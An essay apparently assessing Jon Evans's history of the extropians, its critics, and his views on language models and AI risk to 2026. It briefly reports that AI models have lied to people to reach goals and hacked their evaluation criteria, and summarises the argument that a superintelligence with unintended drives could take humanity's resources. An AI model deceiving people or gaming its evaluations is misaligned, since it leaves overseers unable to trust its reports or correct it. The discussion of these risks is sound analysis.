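
Suppose the settled future would last a billion years. Reaching it ten years late would lose one part in a hundred million of it. An extra one-in-a-hundred chance of never reaching it would lose, on average, one part in a hundred, as much as a delay of ten million years.

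Gleiberman treats the turn to safety as a tactic for protecting a project from attack by admitting its dangers first. But the fear also follows from the extropians' own hopes, because someone who expects an enormous and wonderful future has more to lose. Bostrom could have reached his conclusion sincerely, and this is the most plausible explanation of why an optimistic movement had such worried successors.

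Gleiberman therefore has good evidence for shared aims, but weaker evidence for her claim that the movement disguised its real agenda and used its work on poverty as a stepping stone to it. Hughes's advice shows that some transhumanists wanted a new image, but it was addressed to transhumanists, and the work on poverty began separately.

The philosopher Émile Torres makes a narrower claim in an interview with Sirius, in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?* Torres says existential risk originally meant anything that might stop us from creating a posthuman civilisation. When Sirius brings up nuclear war, Torres agrees that people had talked about extinction before, but says the new part was a particular idea of a desirable future. This is easier to defend than the Trojan horse claim because it concerns a definition rather than anyone's secret motives.

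Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in physics, attacked the whole family of ideas in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argues that humanity's greatest problems are mostly social and that more technology, or more "intelligence", is unlikely to solve them. He is just as doubtful about settling space. If an asteroid like the one that struck 66 million years ago were coming, he would rather stay on Earth than move to the Mars base Elon Musk wants to build. He reasons that nearly everyone on Earth would probably die, but that everyone on Mars would certainly die without supplies.

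*The penalty of Adams* (Ćirković, 2026) is a furious review of Becker's book. Ćirković, an astronomer who once edited a book on global catastrophic risks with Bostrom, is defending his own field. He accuses Becker of contradicting himself by calling superintelligent AI impossible while demanding regulation to prevent it, and by ruling out life in space while warning that the attempt will waste resources. The second charge fails because people can waste money attempting the impossible, as investors in perpetual-motion machines have done. The first would succeed only if preventing superintelligence were Becker's sole reason for regulating AI companies, and there are plenty of others.

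Ćirković has the stronger argument about Mars. Becker judges a settlement by its earliest stage, when it depends most on Earth, but one that had learned to supply itself might survive the asteroid. Whether a settlement could ever supply itself is still an open question.

Ćirković also complains that Becker mistakes a movement found in many cultures for a Californian one. Evans risks the same mistake by beginning his history with a single mailing list, but the objection applies less to him because he traces a few particular movements rather than transhumanism as a whole.

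### Where an idea came from and whether it is true

Becker writes about Silicon Valley's "kept futurists". Ćirković replies that Becker himself had a grant from a billionaire's foundation. Morris says much the same of Laurenson. Readers can use facts like these to decide whose work to check more carefully, but not as a substitute for checking it.

The fear of AI could be justified even if every link in Evans's history is sound and the fear spread from one teenager on a mailing list. Whether a very capable system would resist correction depends on how such systems work, and an email from 1996 has no bearing on that. Rejecting or accepting a belief because of its source is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

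The extropians ended up disagreeing about the danger of AI. Yudkowsky co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Hanson, from the same list, argued in 2023 that future human-level AIs will be "literally our descendants" and that it would be a mistake to fight them for being strange. Ćirković quotes Hanson with approval and calls it "unsupported nonsense" to infer that AI will exterminate us from the idea that it is the next step in evolution. If extropian origins discredited a view, they would discredit both the claim that superhuman AI will kill us and the claim that it won't, and one of those has to be true. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports that four veterans of the list, including More and Yudkowsky, were debating the matter online as recently as January 2026.

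The origin of a belief does affect how much weight we should give to many people sharing it. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to worry about AI if the danger is real as if it isn't. If ten experts start worrying independently, the odds that the danger is real go up by a factor of 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, but the odds only double if nine of them got the worry from the tenth.

Evans's history is thus a reason to treat the rationalists and effective altruists who fear AI as fewer independent sources of opinion than they appear to be. It is not a reason to discount Geoffrey Hinton, who came to fear AI after a career in neural-network research, or anyone in the lineage who has examined the arguments and can defend them.

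### How readers took the series

Few people seem to have reviewed "Extropia's Children" under their own names. Stafforini, a researcher long active in effective altruism, listed Evans's Redux in his bibliography without giving an opinion of it.

Tabarrok's post tests the history indirectly, because in it he told readers of the Effective Altruism Forum that the extropians had influenced their movement. Two other people signed comments. Will Aldred found the pieces "well-written and highly informative", and Arturo Macias was sorry he had missed the list, since he was the right age but had no regular internet access until 2004. Neither disputed the influence. This is very weak evidence, but people who felt slandered by the claim would probably have said so.

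An anonymous forum reader was less friendly and gave up partway through. The reader found the series interesting but thought Evans had a strong Silicon Valley outlook, and mentioned Burning Man and the AI-generated pictures at the top of the chapters. That is hard to dispute given Evans's career, but it would only be a criticism of the history if the outlook had led him to get something wrong or leave something out, and the reader gives no example.

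## Evans on language models and AI risk, 2022 to 2026

In two chapters of "Extropia's Children", Evans turns from the history to the danger of AI. In the summary of chapter 5, "Irrationalism", he asks how worried we should be that Yudkowsky expects a "catastrophic AI apocalypse" and thinks it is too late to stop it. The title of chapter 7, "The Inferno of the Nerds", plays on the old joke that the Singularity is the rapture of the nerds. In that chapter's summary, Evans asks whether people will accidentally create a "dread superintelligent godlike entity" or should worry more about other risks from AI. Both summaries are mocking, but the questions are fair, and the answers depend on why Yudkowsky is so pessimistic.

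### Why Yudkowsky thinks it is too late

In 2022 Yudkowsky suggested, half-jokingly, that humanity should accept its fate and try to "die with dignity". According to a Lawfare review of his later book, he expected that people would not find a way to steer the goals of systems that think and plan better than the smartest humans. He thinks a superintelligence with good goals is possible and would be very desirable, but that we are a long way from knowing how to build one.

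Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, restated the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their story begins with an intelligence explosion, in which an AI that is good at AI research improves itself and so gets better at making further improvements. *More Was Possible*, a review in Asterisk by someone who also worries about superintelligence, calls this probably the most controversial premise among people who share that worry. The premise matters because developers can learn from the failures of weaker systems if AI improves gradually, but might have no chance to recover from the first serious failure if it improves in one leap.

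Soares discussed what goals such a system would have in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an episode about AIs that are "grown" rather than "crafted". Developers adjust billions of numbers until a model behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution. Ancestors who sought out sugar and fat left more descendants, and those descendants now enjoy ice cream, which would have been hard to predict. Similarly, many different drives could make an AI behave well in training, and some could lead to very different behaviour once it has more power.

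The final step requires no malice, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and materials, which people also use. This is the reasoning behind the saying, which Asterisk repeats, that the AI neither hates nor loves you but has other uses for your atoms.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the argument rests on analogy instead of evidence. This is largely right about the analogy with evolution. AI developers choose the training examples, look for bad behaviour and train again, whereas nobody checked what evolved creatures wanted. The analogy shows that training can produce drives nobody intended, but not that those drives will be incompatible with human survival.

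In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blog post named after the book, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that AI models have already lied to people in pursuit of a goal and hacked the criteria used to evaluate them. AI companies have also raced each other and dropped safety commitments, as Yudkowsky said they would. Aaronson thinks this should move any empirically minded person towards Yudkowsky's view, and it should, though perhaps not very far. Rewarding any system for passing tests creates an incentive to cheat, so the cheating supports the claim about unintended drives, but the intelligence explosion remains as speculative as before.

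Yudkowsky's predicted dates have been much worse. Truthdig's hostile article *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* notes that he once expected nanotechnology to kill everyone by 2010, and his own institute to build a superintelligence "probably around 2008 or 2010". He has been better at predicting how AI might misbehave than when anything would happen. His record is a reason to take the danger seriously and to doubt that it is already too late.

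### Evans's 30 out of 100

Evans gave his own estimate in *Doomed to discuss AI*, an episode of the software podcast Changelog & Friends released on 8 September 2023. A host asked him to place himself on a scale from 0, for no doom, to 100, for Yudkowsky. Evans chose 30, "in the long-term", and said he was "really quite unconcerned" about the short to medium term. He rejected predictions that AI will kill everyone and predictions that it will turn people into angels. He was confident that the future would be "really weird", so weird that the scale would look silly in retrospect.

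It isn't clear that his 30 is a probability. If it is, and if doom means extinction, it would justify enormous efforts to reduce the risk, which is hard to reconcile with his relaxed tone. Someone could also easily reach such a number without rejecting any part of Yudkowsky's argument. If they give each of the three steps a two-thirds chance of being right, given the ones before it, the result is 8/27, or about 30%. At 95% for each step, the result is 86%, so people who disagree only moderately about each step can end up with very different estimates.

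Evans thought religion played a part in the movement to stop AI. He told Changelog & Friends that Yudkowsky was its "high priest" and that people who talked of superintelligence were talking of new gods. This may describe the movement's mood well, but it doesn't answer the movement's argument, because no step of that argument depends on faith.

His history of the fear is more interesting. It begins with *Frankenstein*, in which the creature teaches itself to read and other characters fear it will reproduce and take over the world. He also recalled Yudkowsky saying that a story by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had determined the course of his life. If so, the mailing list was not the only source of Yudkowsky's ideas.

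Evans was even calmer about nearer risks. He considered misinformation "more a demand problem than a supply problem", meaning that people look for what they want to believe however much of it there is. He was calm partly because AI seemed to have stalled. He said something astonishing had happened every week between January and March 2023, but since GPT-4 "we have pretty much plateaued". He thought this made the open letter of March 2023, which called on AI companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, look like "a bad call". But GPT-4 had come nearly three years after GPT-3, so six quiet months were very weak evidence of a plateau.

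### "Language is our latent space"

On 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4, Evans set out his view of how LLMs work in "Language is our latent space". He asks why programs that only continue text are so good at many other things.

A model first breaks text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and numbers them. It then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that acts as a position on a map. Real embeddings can have thousands of numbers, but three are enough for an example. Suppose "cat" is (2, 2, 1), "dog" is (2, 1, 2) and "tax" is (2, −2, −1).

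Cosine similarity measures how alike two words are. It is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the product of the lengths of the two lists. The length of a list is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers, so for "cat" it is √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3. The other two lists also have length 3. Cosine similarity ranges from 1 for lists that point the same way, through 0 for lists at right angles, to −1 for lists that point in opposite directions.

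| Pair | Sum of products | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 | 8/9, about 0.89 |
| cat, tax | 4 − 4 − 1 = −1 | −1/9, about −0.11 |
| dog, tax | 4 − 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

These numbers start out random, and training adjusts them as the model learns which words occur in which contexts. "Cat" and "dog" occur in similar sentences, so they end up near each other. A single number in the list needn't mean anything. If you swapped the first and third numbers in all three embeddings, every similarity in the table would stay the same. Evans makes the related point that dictionaries define words using other words, so the meaning lies in the connections.

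The latent space is the space that contains all the embeddings. Transformers, the design behind nearly all LLMs, also have "attention heads", which learn larger patterns such as grammar and the usual flow of a paragraph. Evans compares the embeddings to places on a map and the patterns to the roads between them. Given the start of a journey, the model predicts how it will continue.

His other analogy is "Jungle Snooker", a name he adapted from Eric Jang's "Jungle Basketball". The game is played on a snooker table the size of Central Park, with thousands of pockets and millions of balls numbered from 1 to 32,000. The rules change after every shot, depending on where the cue ball is and which balls have already gone down. The balls represent tokens, and a good sequence of shots represents a good piece of text. Evans writes that an LLM is extremely good at this game but does nothing else, and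 doesn't know that the numbers stand for words.

This last step doesn't follow. A brain receives only nerve impulses, and that doesn't show that people don't understand words. Evans also writes that continuing text is "the only thing we know how to train them to do", which was already out of date. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT further on people's ratings of its answers, which is largely why it behaved like an assistant.

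Evans's main claim is that language is to people what latent space is to a model. People use words to mark which ideas are alike, and over time they have built much of their knowledge about the world into how they use them. A pun, for example, is funny because it puts together two things that belong apart. A model that learns the patterns of language therefore gets a condensed version of that knowledge, along with abilities that nobody knew language had.

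He admits that the idea is speculative and "kind of obvious", and that he can't think offhand of any testable prediction that follows from it. But if language is what matters, it does seem to follow that a model trained first on text should learn an unrelated skill, such as controlling a robot, faster than one trained first on an equal amount of silent video. Evans quotes a comment on PaLM-E, a Google model that was trained on general images and text as well as robot tasks, and did much better than models trained on a single robot task. That fits his idea, but PaLM-E also had far more data, including images, so the result can't show that language made the difference.

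Other writers have had much the same thought. A blogger connected the essay with Ted Underwood's paper *Mapping the latent spaces of culture* in *Language, LLMs, and culture*. The novelist Robin Sloan marvels that people can now distribute software as a paragraph of instructions to an AI agent. He writes that this ability was always "latent in language" and that there was enough text to start with by about 2000. But nobody had anything like ChatGPT in 2000. If Sloan is right about the text, faster chips and better training methods were still missing, so the ability came from them as well as from language.

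Evans expects some readers to conclude that LLMs are overrated because they borrow their power from us. He calls this "100%, 180°, the wrong take". He compares an LLM's tokens to the shadows on the wall of Plato's cave, which are all the chained prisoners see and which they take for reality. Evans argues that our ancestors were in a darker cave before they had language. They could see a rainbow but could hardly describe it to someone who had missed it, and language got them out. He then casts us as the puppet master, who can reach the prisoners only through shadows. If anyone ever builds a machine that truly understands, he thinks language will probably be the way to free it from the cave, which would make today's LLMs a first step.

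The two caves differ in that our ancestors had seen rainbows before they had a word for them, while a model trained only on text can connect the word only to other words. Later models also learn from images and sound, so the difference has shrunk since Evans wrote.

### The expectations of 2023 in late 2026

Evans ended the essay by saying that genuine understanding would probably need "whole new fundamental architectures and/or training techniques". He also expected the models of 2023 to look "almost comically crude" within five years, by March 2028.

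The second has come true early. In September 2023 Evans and his hosts complained that ChatGPT had no information from after September 2021, and Evans said GitHub's Copilot wrote about 30% of his code. In 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed about primitive sets, sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Jared Lichtman, who had spent four years proving a related conjecture, said the proof was from "The Book", Erdős's imaginary collection of the most beautiful proofs. AI systems have since solved much more famous problems.

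Most of the known change was in training. Models whose designs are public are still based on the transformer, though engineers have altered it in many ways. In September 2024, a year after Evans described the plateau, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Developers give such a model problems whose answers a computer can check. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. In terms of Jungle Snooker, models once learned mainly by predicting other players' next shots, and now they also play whole frames and learn from the ones they win.

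Evans said that something new was needed, but his "and/or" covers so much that almost any major advance would count. *Language, LLMs, and culture* agreed with him but made a narrower claim, "Yes, we'll need a whole new architecture", which has held up less well.

Whether LLMs now genuinely understand anything depends on what "understand" means. If understanding an idea means using it correctly in a situation nobody has met before, a beautiful new proof is about the best evidence there could be. Evans seems to want more, since he writes that LLMs don't grasp the concepts words refer to and associates the next stage with curiosity, agency and "a kind of awareness". A proof can be correct even if its author is aware of nothing, so success in mathematics can't show whether LLMs are aware, and it isn't obvious what would.

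*AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* gives a more careful version of his suspicion, though its writer regretted the word "plateau" in a June 2026 update. The chess program Stockfish 18 easily beats Stockfish 17, which easily beats Stockfish 16, but none of them is going to take over the world. LLMs might likewise improve forever at some things and still lack others that a world-changing AI would need.

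This view fits everything models have done so far, which is a weakness unless its supporters say which abilities models will continue to lack. It is also less comforting than it sounds, because if LLMs lack something important, somebody may build another kind of AI that has it, and may use LLMs to do so. Evans's position in 2023, calm about the next few years and at 30 in the long run, makes good sense on this view. But his calm also depended on limits that a new training method began to overcome within a year.

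### The posts of 2026

In 2024 and 2025 Evans built and tested AI agents for a living, and his posts from the first half of 2026 are more about using models than about what goes on inside them. Around February he published a guide called "How to OpenClaw your Raspberry Pi". OpenClaw is a project for running an always-on AI agent. According to Evans's introduction, as reproduced by Reletter, the owner gives the agent skills such as searching the web, summarizing emails or deploying code, and talks to it through a messaging app. An agent with access to someone's email and code can act on a mistake before its owner notices, whereas a chatbot would just give a bad answer. Evans's question in chapter 7 allows for ordinary near-term risks like this, which don't require a godlike entity.

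"Simulation, psychosis, and trajectory", from around the same time, opens with a question about an overturned tortoise from the film *Blade Runner*. Examiners in the film ask such questions to tell artificial people from real ones by their emotional reactions. They face the problem Evans raised in 2023, of judging from responses alone whether there is anything behind them. "Psychosis" had meanwhile become a popular word for the delusions that some heavy chatbot users develop. If Evans means it in that sense, he had identified a danger to individuals that his 2023 remarks left out.

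The change in his own trade, software engineering, is clearer. In 2023 he liked the name "Copilot" because it implied that a human still landed the plane. "Engineering Is The New Design", from about March 2026, begins in the past tense, saying that for decades software engineers "were the elect, the sorcerers, the speakers of mysteries".

In "On Rigor and LLMs", from about May, Evans begins by saying that those engineers could rely on a conventional program to run the same way every time, barring a freak hardware fault. LLM services often give different answers to the same question, partly because they choose among likely tokens at random. Even with that randomness turned off, answers can vary, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025) discusses a paper that explains why.

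Computers round their results, so the order of an addition can change its total. If you keep only three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. An LLM service processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size affects the order of the sums. A tiny difference in a total can change which token the model picks, and the rest of the answer then changes too. According to the paper, the constantly changing batch size is the main reason answers vary.

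Engineers can therefore make a model much more repeatable if they accept that it will run more slowly. That wouldn't give it the reliability Evans values in ordinary software. A repeatable model can make the same mistake every time, and a small change in the wording of a question can still produce a very different answer.

Evans has changed his mind least about writing. In 2023 he said that models would tend toward the median and wouldn't produce groundbreaking art "with the current architectures", because their designers had made them follow the most common approach. In "Propositional Content", from about June 2026, he grants that LLMs "write flawless prose" but calls them "generally, bad-to-terrible writers". He adds that this may seem strange to people who don't read or write much, which he thinks is most people.

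His 2023 explanation is only partly right. A model that learns to predict text has to learn unusual continuations as well as common ones, or it would predict unusual writers badly. Much of the sameness in LLM writing comes from later training, which rewards answers that raters like and can leave a model repeating a few patterns. This narrowing is called mode collapse, and Gwern's *‘AI mode collapse’ directory* collects writing about it. If mode collapse is the main cause, better training could make LLMs better writers without any new architecture.

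Gwern's list also includes a 2026 article arguing that AI very likely wrote a prize-winning story published in *Granta*. If so, a model has written at least one story good enough to win a prize, perhaps with a person picking the best of many drafts. That would not contradict Evans's claim, which he qualified with "generally".
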